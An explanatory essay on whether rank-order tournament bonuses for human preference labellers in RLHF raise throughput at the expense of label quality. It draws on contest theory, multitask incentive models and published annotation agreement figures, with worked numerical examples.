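# Do rank-based bonuses for human preference labellers raise throughput at the cost of label quality?

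## Preference labels, pay schemes and what the claim says

A preference label is a person's judgement of which of two or more AI answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models buy these labels in large numbers and train their models on them. The people who make the judgements are called labellers, annotators, raters or crowd workers. Their employers want many labels quickly, but also want each label to reflect some thought. One way to push labellers harder is to pay a bonus to those who rank highest among their colleagues. Economists call a scheme with fixed prizes for relative performance a rank-order tournament, and have developed theory about how it affects effort. No randomised experiment appears to have tested rank-based bonuses on preference labelling, so the evidence has to come from that theory and similar kinds of work.

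### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Developers use preference labels mostly where nobody can check an answer mechanically. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but there is no such test for a poem or a piece of advice. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists. Judging is also easier than writing, and people can often pick the better of two answers when they could have written neither.

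*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection. The chipmaker NVIDIA took prompts from public records of chatbot conversations and had two different models answer each one. Three to five labellers independently compared the two answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. Each labeller justified the verdict in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but not use a language model. For each item, NVIDIA kept the three verdicts that agreed most and averaged them, discarding items where even those three lay far apart. The final dataset has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, recruited and managed by two contractors, Scale AI and Translated.

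The developer next trains a reward model, which gives every answer a single number and learns to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred. The usual formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the two answers have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that a person picks A. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate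 reward model. In both methods, a label records only that a person preferred one answer to the other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the model can learn from the comparison even if both answers are wrong.

AI models now supply part of this feedback, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. But Anthropic still engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

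Throughput is the number of labels that one labeller or a whole workforce finishes per unit of time. It matters to the buyer because labels become less useful as the model changes; ideally, they compare answers from the model currently in training or a closely related one. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about half a million dollars, as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer hoping for visible improvement by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers also tend to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, so high throughput at the start can be less valuable than it appears.

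### Four ways to pay a labeller

Hourly pay depends only on time worked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, people recruited through the online platform Prolific compared chatbot answers for $14 an hour. A piece rate is a fixed payment for each finished item. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a rate of $0.01 per comparison on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both examples come from research studies, not commercial labelling.

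A threshold bonus is extra pay for anyone whose measured work passes a set standard, regardless of how others do. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a binary contract, because a worker gets either the base pay or the base plus the bonus. The paper compares it with linear pay, which rises steadily with measured quality. A rank-based bonus depends instead on a worker's place relative to others.

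Three hypothetical labellers each work an eight-hour day. Their employer measures their accuracy by mixing in gold questions, which are items whose answers it already trusts.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels finished | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Accuracy on gold questions | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Hourly pay: $15 an hour | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Piece rate: $1 a label | $160 | $120 | $80 |
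| Threshold bonus: $12 an hour, plus $36 for accuracy of 80% or more | $96 | $132 | $132 |
| Rank-based bonus on labels finished: $12 an hour, plus $48 for first place and $24 for second | $144 | $120 | $96 |
| Rank-based bonus on accuracy: same base and prizes | $96 | $120 | $144 |

Every scheme costs the employer $360 for the day, so the schemes differ only in how they divide the money. The piece rate pays Ana twice what it pays Chloe. The threshold bonus scheme gives Ben and Chloe the same bonus, since both meet the threshold.

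Suppose a fourth labeller joins, with an accuracy of 95%. Chloe keeps her threshold bonus. Under the accuracy ranking, she drops to second place and loses $24, and Ben loses his whole prize, although neither has worked any worse. The employer knows in advance that the ranking will cost $72 in prizes, whereas its bill for threshold bonuses grows with each person who passes.

The number of paid places and the prize gap can vary separately in such a tournament. Here two places are paid, whereas a winner-take-all tournament would give the whole $72 to the top labeller. The prize gap, which economists call the prize spread, is the difference in pay between winning and losing, here $24 for each step up.

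The table also holds each labeller's speed and accuracy fixed. Real labellers know how they are paid and can change both in response, which is the reason for offering a bonus.

### Measuring quality without an answer key

Label quality is how well a label reflects a careful, honest judgement. An employer can check labels for photographs of cats and dogs against the truth, but two careful people may legitimately prefer different answers, as Liu and colleagues stress, so an unusual preference label does not prove a mistake. A labeller may also have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one labeller rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

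Liu and colleagues use a simple model of the employer's problem. A labeller judges an item carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise tosses a coin. The employer wants a high η but cannot observe it, so it has to infer η from something it can count. Four such measures recur in the literature.

Gold questions are the most direct check. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and the researchers included some pairs of identical answers. Those pairs received the expected top score in 46 of 48 ratings. Gold questions like these catch labellers who aren't reading, but they reveal little about close calls, because an item with an answer everyone trusts is usually easy. A labeller who learns to spot the gold questions can also be careful only on those. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persisted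 even among people who passed attention checks.

Agreement with an expert or with other labellers needs no answer key, but on close comparisons it barely separates care from guesswork. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the chance that a labeller matches an expert is

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

where p is the chance that a careful labeller prefers answer A and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 0.9, a fully careful labeller matches the expert 82% of the time and a coin-tosser 50%. If both are 0.6, the careful labeller manages only 52%. The researchers calculated that on three of four real preference datasets an expert would have to check at least 100 to 500 labels per person to tell good work from poor with reasonable confidence, and that estimate is optimistic. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, they consider this infeasible. Agreement also counts an honest minority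 view as an error, and it gives full marks to a bias that everybody shares, such as a taste for longer answers.

Liu and colleagues therefore prefer to test a labeller's consistency with their own earlier answers. The employer shows some items twice and counts the matches. The chance of a match is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ is how often a careful person's second answer amounts to a fresh guess. The method works well if δ is small, as the researchers expect, but some evidence suggests it is not. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the participants were judging answers to their own questions, which should make their opinions more stable.

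Self-consistency also misses some bad labelling. A labeller who always picks the longer answer can work very fast and score perfectly. So can a conscientious labeller who has misunderstood the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" throughout. Unstable judgements also don't simply cancel out. In a dataset of harm ratings that they analysed, the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half.

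The trained model's performance is the measure closest to what the employer is paying for. But developers only learn it late, and it reflects thousands of people's labels, often mixed with AI-generated data, so it cannot show which labeller did well. A quicker measure is the reward model's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy". Both measures can help a company decide whether wrong labels are harming its model, but neither can be used to rank individual workers for a bonus.

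### How often labellers agree

Two labellers who choose between two answers by tossing a coin will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure on the same scale.

Recent figures for agreement between labellers are mostly moderate. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and alpha was 0.47 after the researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and another preferred one of the answers. When two people both chose a preferred answer, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400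 pairs of dementia-care responses with a kappa of 0.52.

Experts also often disagree about which output is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.428, though the researchers had chosen to keep pairs of similar quality, which lowers agreement. Agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked professionals to compare work from their own occupations, for evaluation rather than training. The comparisons took over an hour each on average, and the experts still agreed only 71% of the time. Agreement was lower, at 56.0%, in *STATe-of-Thoughts*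 (2026), where people who had passed two attention checks chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

The weighted kappa of 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report looks much higher than these, but they calculated it after removing outlying labels and high-disagreement items, with a formula that penalises small differences only lightly. The older figure of 0.878, for NVIDIA's 2024 collection, followed similar filtering. According to Wang and colleagues, the first general-purpose collections, from 2022 and 2023, relied on crowd workers or volunteers with limited quality control.

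A typical agreement rate near 71% makes it hard to rank labellers by agreement. If an employer checks 100 labels from each of two equally careful people, their rates will differ by six or more percentage points by chance in over a third of cases, which could easily decide who gets the bonus.

### Three claims in one question

The title's question contains three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

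- Rank-based bonuses raise throughput.
- Rank-based bonuses lower label quality.
- The theory of rank-order tournaments predicts both effects.

A rank-based bonus could raise throughput without lowering quality if labellers on hourly pay had been working below their capacity. If people far down the ranking stop trying, quality could fall with no gain in throughput. Higher throughput and lower quality could also occur together for reasons outside tournament theory, or the theory could predict something else for the particular ranking used. The original pay scheme also matters, because a bonus added to hourly pay has more room to raise speed than one that replaces a piece rate, which already rewards speed.

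The effect of a rank-based bonus depends heavily on what the ranking counts. Strong pay for a measured part of a job tends to draw effort away from an unmeasured part, which economists call the multitask problem. A prize for the most labels rewards speed but not care, and a prize for accuracy does roughly the reverse. A prize for agreement rewards predicting the other labellers' answers, which need not mean judging well. Among the three invented labellers, Ana wins on labels finished and Chloe on accuracy. If the employer ranks them by correct labels minus wrong ones, assuming that their accuracy on the gold questions holds for all their work, Ben comes first with 72, and Ana and Chloe tie on 64.

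## Theory: how prizes by rank raise effort

A prize for rank makes people work harder only if extra work improves their chance of winning. Lazear and Rosen (1981) built the standard model of this in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, with careers in mind. A vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, even though their skills have not suddenly tripled. Lazear and Rosen explained the jump as a prize that motivates everyone who might one day win it. The same reasoning applies to a weekly bonus for labellers.

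### Two workers and one prize

Two equally able workers each choose an effort, e. Each one's output is effort plus luck, and for a labeller luck might mean short prompts or slow software. The worker with the higher output receives W1 and the other receives W2. Effort has a cost, C(e), which is the money value of the tiredness and lost time, and each further unit costs more than the last. If P is the chance of winning, a worker expects

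P·W1 + (1 − P)·W2 − C(e)

Each worker raises effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. What it brings in is the prize gap, W1 − W2, times the increase in P. An extra label changes the result only when the two workers would otherwise have nearly tied, and *Robust Tournaments* (2025) traces incentives in larger contests to near ties as well. Let g be the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. If both work equally hard, they nearly tie when that difference is close to zero, so one more unit of effort raises P by g(0). Effort therefore settles where

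(W1 − W2)·g(0) = C′(e)

with C′(e) standing for the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Raising both prizes by the same amount leaves effort unchanged, though it may persuade more people to take part. More luck makes near ties rarer and so reduces effort.

Suppose two labellers on hourly pay compete for a weekly $40 bonus for finishing more labels than the other. Each labeller's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 labels. Then g(0) is 1/(2 × 20 × √π), or about 0.0141, so an extra label raises the chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points, which is worth about $0.56. If the marginal cost starts at zero and rises by $0.04 with each extra label, both labellers stop at about 14 extra labels, where it reaches $0.56. If the standard deviation of luck doubles to 40 labels, g(0) halves and they stop at about seven.

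The equation shows only that neither labeller gains from a small change in effort. It doesn't rule out that one would do better by making no extra effort at all. A labeller who competes has an even chance of winning $40, worth $20, and bears an effort cost of about $4, which leaves $16. One who makes no extra effort while the rival adds 14 labels still wins 31% of the time, which is worth about $12.40, so competing is better.

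This check can fail if there is too little luck. Lazear and Rosen write that "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." With a standard deviation of five labels, the equation gives 56 extra labels each, at an effort cost of $64, for a prize worth $20 on average. Either labeller would rather quit, but then the other could ease off, which would tempt the first one back, so no steady level of effort exists.

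In the original example, each labeller's chance of winning is still one half, as it would be if neither had made an effort. The employer gets 28 extra labels, but both labellers would be better off if they agreed to make less effort. Lazear and Rosen assume that workers don't collude, which is more plausible for strangers on an online platform than for colleagues in one office.

### When ranking beats individual pay

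The $40 tournament has the same effect on effort as a piece rate of $0.56 for each extra label. Lazear and Rosen prove that if workers care only about their average earnings, then for any piece rate, some prize gap produces the same effort, and the employer can adjust base pay so that the total cost is the same. If an extra label is worth $1 to the employer, the best prize gap is $1/g(0), or about $71, and each labeller adds 25 labels.

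Workers who dislike risk may prefer a tournament to a piece rate, or the reverse. In Lazear and Rosen's numerical examples, people with plenty of other income prefer the tournament over a wider range of luck, and people with little other income are more likely to prefer the piece rate. A labeller who needs the bonus to pay rent is in the second group, although luck partly evens out if the contest runs every week.

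A threshold bonus does better than the tournament in the simplest case. Suppose the employer pays $40 to each of the two labellers who passes a fixed standard, set so that each has an even chance of passing. The expected cost is still $40, but each labeller adds 20 labels instead of 14, because the result no longer depends on the rival's luck as well as their own. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, prove a general version for workers who dislike risk. If each worker's luck is independent of everyone else's, the best contract based on individual output always does at least as well as the best tournament.

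Ranking has an advantage when some of the luck affects all workers alike. A batch of unusually long prompts may slow everybody equally, which makes a fixed standard harder to reach but doesn't change who comes first. Green and Stokey give the example of salesmen whose sales depend partly on regional conditions that head office can't observe. Suppose the labellers face a shared shock with a standard deviation of 40 labels, and learn its size only after choosing their effort. The threshold bonus now adds only nine labels per person, while the tournament still adds 14. The two schemes raise output equally when the shared shock varies as much as each person's own luck.

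Green and Stokey show that a tournament beats individual contracts when the shared shock varies enough or there are enough workers. With many rivals, individual luck largely cancels out, and a worker's rank accurately measures output after allowing for the shock. If 50 labellers compete and the top 25 get $40 each, every labeller adds about 20 labels, as many as under a threshold bonus with no shared shock.

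How much this favours ranking labellers depends on which shocks they share. A change of guidelines may affect everyone on a project, but a labeller who gets medical questions while others get greetings has had individual bad luck. An employer can also remove a shared shock without ranking. Green and Stokey cite a result of the economist Bengt Holmström that an optimal contract needs only the worker's own output and the group average. An employer whose software counts labels can easily compute both.

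Lazear and Rosen recommend piece rates where output is easy to count, as it is for salesmen, and tournaments where rank is easier to observe than output, as it may be for executives. By that reasoning, ranking labellers makes more sense for quality than for throughput, which is easy to count.

But the available quality scores are noisy. In *High-Effort Crowds*, Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) applied tournament theory to paid crowd work. The scores came from gold questions or from peer prediction, which scores a person's answers by their statistical relation to other people's. They define a score's sensitivity as how fast its average rises with effort, divided by its standard deviation, and prove that a more sensitive score never requires more prize money for the same effort.

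The agreement formula of Liu and colleagues shows how much this could matter for preference labels. In the earlier example, full care raised a labeller's match rate with an expert by 32 percentage points on clear comparisons but by only two on close ones. If the expert checks 100 answers, the standard deviation of the match rate is four or five points in both cases. An employer would therefore need a prize gap about 20 times as large to motivate the same care on close comparisons as on clear ones.

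### How many places to pay

An employer with a fixed budget must choose between a few large prizes and many small ones. Suppose 50 labellers, with the same luck and effort costs as before, compete for $1,000, so each expects $20 if all work equally hard. The two-worker equation still applies if we replace g(0) with the increase in a labeller's chance of winning a prize per unit of extra effort.

| Paid places | Prize for each | Extra labels per person | Effort cost per person |
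|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $40 | 20 | $8 |
| 20 | $50 | 24 | $11 |
| 10 | $100 | 34 | $24 |
| 1 | $1,000 | 56 | $63 |

Effort appears to rise down the whole table as larger prizes go to fewer people, but the equation does not hold in the last two rows. There, the effort costs labellers more than the $20 it earns them on average, so they would do better to ignore the contest and collect their hourly pay, and some will drop out.

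Zhang and Schoenebeck add the requirement that average pay must cover the cost of effort. A winner-take-all tournament would otherwise be the cheapest way to get a given effort from a large group, but the requirement usually means the employer has to pay more people, for instance by giving equal prizes to everyone above some rank. Enlarging a single prize doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes everyone work harder, which raises their cost of effort.

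They also simulated 52 workers, using two real crowd-work datasets to set the accuracy of the answers. Paying by rank produced the same effort as linear pay for much less money at almost every level of effort. Linear pay was expensive because the employer couldn't fine anyone for a low score. In their example, full effort earns an average score of 10 and slightly less effort earns 9.9. A rate high enough to make the last 0.1 points worth earning pays $100 for work that costs the worker $10. Because the workers were simulated and identical, the results can't show how real labellers would respond.

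The best number of paid places also depends on how luck is distributed. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, extended the Lazear–Rosen model to many workers and found that a single prize produces the most effort if luck is normally distributed and everyone still takes part. If extreme luck is common, one person is often too far ahead for anyone else's extra effort to change who comes first. Near ties are then more frequent at lower ranks, so the employer should share the money among more ranks. In the most extreme cases, it should pay everyone but the last. Ryvkin and Wu (2024), in *The psychology of prizes*, found that more equal prizes are also better if workers feel losses more strongly than gains.

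Other models replace luck with differences in ability. In Moldovanu and Sela's *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), each contestant knows their own ability but not the others', and the highest effort always wins. A single prize draws the most effort if each further unit of effort is no harder than the last. Several prizes may draw more if each further unit is harder, as it probably is for a tired labeller.

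A second prize makes contestants of middling ability try harder, because they have a better chance of second place than of first, but the ablest ease off because coming second is no longer so bad. Moldovanu and Sela work out an example with three contestants in which each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The best split there is about 63% for first place and 37% for second. Their formulas imply that, compared with a single prize, this split cuts the ablest contestant's effort by a quarter and raises the median contestant's by 14%. Average effort rises by only 4%, so in this example the split affects who makes the effort more than how much the employer gets.

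Taking part may require effort, since a labeller has to read the instructions before earning anything. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) models a contest in which equally able people decide whether to enter and how good a contribution to make. For a broad range of cost functions, including linear ones, a single prize maximises the expected quality of the best entry. Charging a small entry fee and giving the proceeds to the winner improves the best entry further, even though fewer people enter.

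An employer buying preference labels uses nearly all of them, so average or total quality matters more than the quality of the best label. Ghosh and McAfee find that moving money from the winner to lower ranks reduces average quality if costs are linear, but raises it if costs grow exponentially and the budget is large.

Employers may also compete for workers or choose whom to admit. Deng and Li (2025), in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, find that when workers can choose among rival contests, a single prize is still best for an employer who wants effort. An employer who wants as many participants as possible above a certain skill does best with a set of equal prizes. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) considers an employer who can shortlist candidates. Total effort is highest if everyone on the shortlist except the person who finishes last receives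 an equal prize, and in large contests the best shortlist includes at most about 32% of the candidates. Excluding most candidates would suit a small specialist project better than one that needs thousands of labellers.

### Unequal workers

Now suppose the two labellers in the main example are no longer equally fast, and one normally finishes 40 more labels a week than the other. Both still have the same cost of extra effort. The finish is close only if the slower labeller is luckier by about 40 labels, and the density g at 40 is 37% of its value at zero. An extra label is therefore worth about $0.21 to either of them. Each labeller adds about five labels instead of 14, because the faster one can win without trying much harder and the slower one will probably lose anyway. The employer gets 10 extra labels for the same $40, instead of 28.

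Economists call this the discouragement effect. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) finds related effects across a wide range of contests in which luck affects the result. The same reasoning applies during a contest. If one labeller is 40 labels ahead of another on Wednesday, a live leaderboard shows both of them the gap. The leader is in much the same position as a labeller who began with that advantage, and less time remains for luck to reverse it.

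The employer could restore the original effort by raising the prize gap to about $109, or by giving the slower labeller a head start of 40 labels. Lazear and Rosen show that handicaps can work well if the employer knows each person's ability. The employer could also run separate leagues for fast and slow workers, but would have to assign people by past performance, because in the model even a weak worker expects to earn more in the stronger league.

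In larger contests, the effect depends on how far a worker is from the last paid place. If 50 labellers compete for 25 prizes of $40, someone whose expected output is 40 labels above or below the cut-off produces fewer than three extra labels, while someone right at the cut-off produces about 20. Moving the cut-off therefore changes who has a reason to work. *Player strength and effort in contests* proves that with three or more contestants, stronger ones work harder than weaker ones if only first place pays, but less hard if every place except the last pays. An employer worried about its slowest labellers would therefore want many paid places.

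Evidence from sport supports only part of the discouragement argument. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) examined darts matches and found that weaker players did substantially worse as the difference in ability grew. Stronger players did slightly better, although the theory predicts they would ease off. Effort may also affect accuracy at darts differently from how it affects the number of labels someone finishes in a week.

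### One output

The Lazear–Rosen model predicts that rank-based bonuses raise throughput if the prize gap is large enough, luck is moderate and the labellers are fairly evenly matched. It doesn't predict that they lower quality, because each worker has only one output. If that output is the number of labels finished, every label counts the same and nobody can save time by reading less carefully. If it is accuracy, the model predicts more accurate labels but doesn't address how many are finished. Predicting a fall in quality requires a model in which workers can divide their effort between speed and care, take risks or misreport their judgements.

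## Theory: when ranked workers trade care for speed or shade their answers

A labeller can finish more comparisons in a day by working harder or by skimming the longer answers. Lazear and Rosen's one-output model leaves out skimming. Models that include skimming or dishonest answers can predict worse labels, but only under some ways of ranking workers.

### Paying for the part that is easy to count

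Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed the multitask problem, in which pay for the measured part of a job draws effort from the rest. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and both could be right. Similarly, a piece rate in a factory may raise volume but lower quality if only volume is easy to measure.

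The outcome depends on how effort on speed and effort on care interact. They are substitutes if more of one makes the other harder for the worker, and complements if it makes the other easier. They are probably substitutes for a labeller who already works at a good pace. They could be complements for one who is bored and distracted, since concentrating would improve both. In that case a bonus for speed would also produce more careful labels.

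Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for an employer who can measure speed but not care. If the worker doesn't mind risk, it comes to

bonus per extra label = value of a label − γ × value of a unit of care

where γ (gamma) is the amount of care that the worker gives up for each extra label. Suppose a label is worth $1 and γ is 0.5. The best bonus is $0.50 if a unit of care is also worth $1, and it falls to zero if a unit of care is worth $2. If care is worth even more, the employer would do best to penalise speed.

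In their most extreme example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The builder splits one pool of attention between these, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The best contract is then a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention to it. A builder on a fixed fee has no reason to favour one part of the job, and so follows the owner's instructions.

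This result assumes that people will do some work without extra pay because they take some pleasure in it. For labelling, this means that people on hourly pay read with some care out of interest or conscience, and a speed bonus can eliminate that care. The bonus can reduce care only slightly among labellers who already skim everything.

Besides changing the bonus, an employer can divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. An employer can't split the speed and care of a single judgement between two people, but it could pay some labellers bonuses for comparisons with checkable answers and give open-ended comparisons to others on hourly pay.

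### The $40 tournament with speed and care

Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed individual pay, but the same reasoning extends to the two labellers who compete for a weekly $40 bonus. Let e1 be each one's extra speed, in labels per week, and e2 their extra care. Both start from the level that the labeller would choose on hourly pay alone, so a negative e2 means less care than before the contest. One unit of care takes as much effort as one extra label would. The cost of effort is

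(k/2)(e1² + e2² + 2γe1e2)

with k equal to $0.04, as in the one-output example. The employer ranks the labellers by e1 + w·e2 plus luck, where w is the weight on care. Let R be the prize gap times g(0), which is about $0.56 if luck has the same spread as before. That is how much an extra point on the ranking score is worth to a labeller.

Each labeller adds speed until its marginal cost equals R, and care until its marginal cost equals w·R. Solving the two equations together gives

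change in speed = (1 − γw)R / (k(1 − γ²))

change in care = (w − γ)R / (k(1 − γ²))

The ratio R/k is 14.1. If γ is 0.5, the results are as follows.

| What the ranking counts | Change in speed | Change in care |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only (w = 0) | +18.8 | −9.4 |
| Labels, plus care at half weight (w = 0.5) | +14.1 | 0 |
| Labels and care equally (w = 1) | +9.4 | +9.4 |
| Care only | −9.4 | +18.8 |

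These numbers are illustrative because the value of γ is assumed. In the formula, care falls if its weight in the ranking, w, is below γ and rises if w is above γ. Speed rises if w is below 1/γ. Here γ is 0.5, so any weight between 0.5 and 2 improves both. A larger prize makes these changes larger but doesn't reverse them, so an employer can't make workers more careful by raising the prize for the most labels.

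Ranking by labels alone produces 4.7 more labels here than the 14 in the one-output model, because workers can work faster by reading less carefully. If a unit of care is worth $2 to the employer and a label is worth $1, the lost care cancels the whole value of the extra labels, and the employer gains nothing for the $40 it spent.

A piece rate of $0.56 for each extra label would lower quality by the same amount, because it gives labellers the same reward for speed and none for care. The loss of quality in this model therefore comes from rewarding only the number of labels, not from ranking. If γ were −0.5, making speed and care complements, even a ranking based only on the number of labels would raise care by 9.4.

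Measuring care also introduces errors. Suppose the employer weights speed and care equally, but errors in the care score have a standard deviation of 40 units, while luck in speed still has a standard deviation of 20 labels. The combined standard deviation rises from 20 to about 45, and R falls by more than half. Speed and care now each rise by 4.2 instead of 9.4. Noise weakens both incentives equally, so it can't turn the gain in care into a loss. Variance is an adequate measure of noise in this example because all the luck is normally distributed. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, show that it is not adequate for every kind of luck.

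Noise can still do harm if it leads the employer to put less weight on care. With γ at 0.5, reducing w from 1 to 0.25 would leave labellers less careful than they were on hourly pay.

A ranking may also reward care more on some comparisons than on others. Under the agreement formula of Liu and colleagues, ranking labellers by how often they match an expert rewards care on a close comparison only about one-sixteenth as much as care on a clear one. Labellers who can tell the two kinds apart would therefore take more trouble over the clear comparisons and rush the close ones. Average accuracy on gold questions could then rise while labels on the hardest comparisons get worse.

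A simple ranking rule can implicitly set how much accuracy counts relative to speed. Ben, who produced 120 labels at 80% accuracy, came first when the employer ranked workers by correct labels minus wrong ones. Under that rule, one more label of his usual quality adds 0.6 to his score, and one more percentage point of accuracy adds 2.4. He should slow down only if he can gain a percentage point of accuracy by giving up fewer than four labels.

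### Tournaments with several tasks

*Multitask Rank Order Tournaments* (Franckx, D'Amato and Brose, 2004) gives a more general model, with two workers and any number of tasks. The employer announces a weight for each task, and the worker with the higher weighted total wins. Workers choose their effort on each task by the rule above, so that marginal cost equals the prize gap times g(0) times the task's weight. The employer can get the mix of effort it wants by setting the weights in proportion to the workers' marginal cost of effort on each task. If the workers don't mind risk, such a tournament can achieve the best possible outcome.

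For workers who do mind risk, Franckx and colleagues extend Green and Stokey's comparison of tournaments with individual pay to jobs with several tasks. Their formulas imply that when workers share no luck, a tournament imposes about three times the cost of risk that a piece rate does for the same effort. With a single task, the tournament is better when shared luck varies more than about twice as much as each worker's own. Shared errors that move scores on several tasks in the same direction also favour ranking, for example if a reviewer marks everybody harshly on both clarity and accuracy.

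Franckx and colleagues acknowledge that tournaments lose one attraction when workers have several tasks. With one task, the employer only has to see who is ahead, but with several it must measure each worker's performance on every task. It still gains nothing by understating that performance, since the total prize money is fixed. This could reassure labellers who can't check their quality scores. However, the model assumes the employer has a noisy measure of performance on every task. If the employer has no measure of care on close comparisons, it can't reward that care, whatever weight it announces.

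Ranking may even help protect a measure from manipulation. Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose paying teachers according to how their pupils rank against comparable pupils elsewhere. Under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to divide their effort in the way that is best for society. Because it uses only the order of the scores, the authorities can set a completely new test each time without making it equivalent to the last one, so teachers have no reason to drill pupils for a particular form of test. In a field experiment in Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, found that this scheme and threshold payments both raised test scores.

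An employer of labellers could similarly use new gold questions every week without having to keep them equally difficult. New questions would make the answers harder to memorise, but they wouldn't make gold questions any more like close comparisons.

Competition can also discourage useful work that doesn't appear in a labeller's own score. Tang and Xu (2024), in *Multiple prizes for multiple tasks*, study tournaments in which effort on one task affects how well rivals perform. A labeller who explains an ambiguous guideline to colleagues helps them overtake her in the ranking. Hourly pay creates no such conflict, and under an individual piece rate she loses only the time spent explaining. An employer could offer a separate prize for helping if it can measure help.

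### Gambling for first place

Someone who cares only about rank may prefer a risky strategy to one with a better average result. Suppose a labeller trails a rival by 40 labels, and chance variation in each one's remaining output has a standard deviation of 20 labels. If neither makes any extra effort, the trailing labeller has an 8% chance of winning. Switching to an unfamiliar type of task that doubles the trailing labeller's standard deviation raises that chance to 19%, even if the new task is no faster on average. A leader has the opposite incentive.

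Risk can also affect which answers labellers choose. Suppose an employer ranks 50 labellers by how often they match an expert on 100 close comparisons. Honest, careful labellers match the expert 52% of the time, as in the earlier example. One labeller suspects that length sways the expert, but doesn't know whether the expert prefers long answers or short ones. Always choosing the longer answer would match the expert 60% of the time if the expert prefers long answers and 40% if the expert prefers short ones. If both preferences are equally likely, this shortcut averages 50%, slightly worse than honest judgement.

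| Paid places out of 50 | Chance of a prize: honest judgement | Chance of a prize: always the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 39% |
| 25 | 50% | 48% |
| 40 | 80% | 53% |

An honest labeller's mistakes partly cancel out over 100 comparisons, so few honest labellers finish far ahead of the rest. The shortcut relies on one guess about all the comparisons, so it can produce a very high score if the guess is good and a low one if it is bad. When only first place earns a bonus, the chance of a very high score matters far more than the two points the shortcut loses on average, because coming last pays the same as coming second. The shortcut no longer helps when at least half of the places earn a bonus.

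Zhang and Schoenebeck prove a general version for winner-take-all tournaments with at least three contestants and normally distributed scores. However much a dishonest strategy lowers a contestant's average score, a large enough increase in variance can make up for it. With enough variance, the contestant comes first almost half the time. Their simulations match the pattern in the table: when more places won prizes, misreporting needed a larger increase in variance to succeed.

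Linear pay would not reward this gamble, because a lower average score would mean less pay. Unlike the trade-off between speed and care, this danger comes from the way rank turns scores into pay. A threshold bonus with a very high standard creates the same danger, because it also rewards taking a small chance of a very high score.

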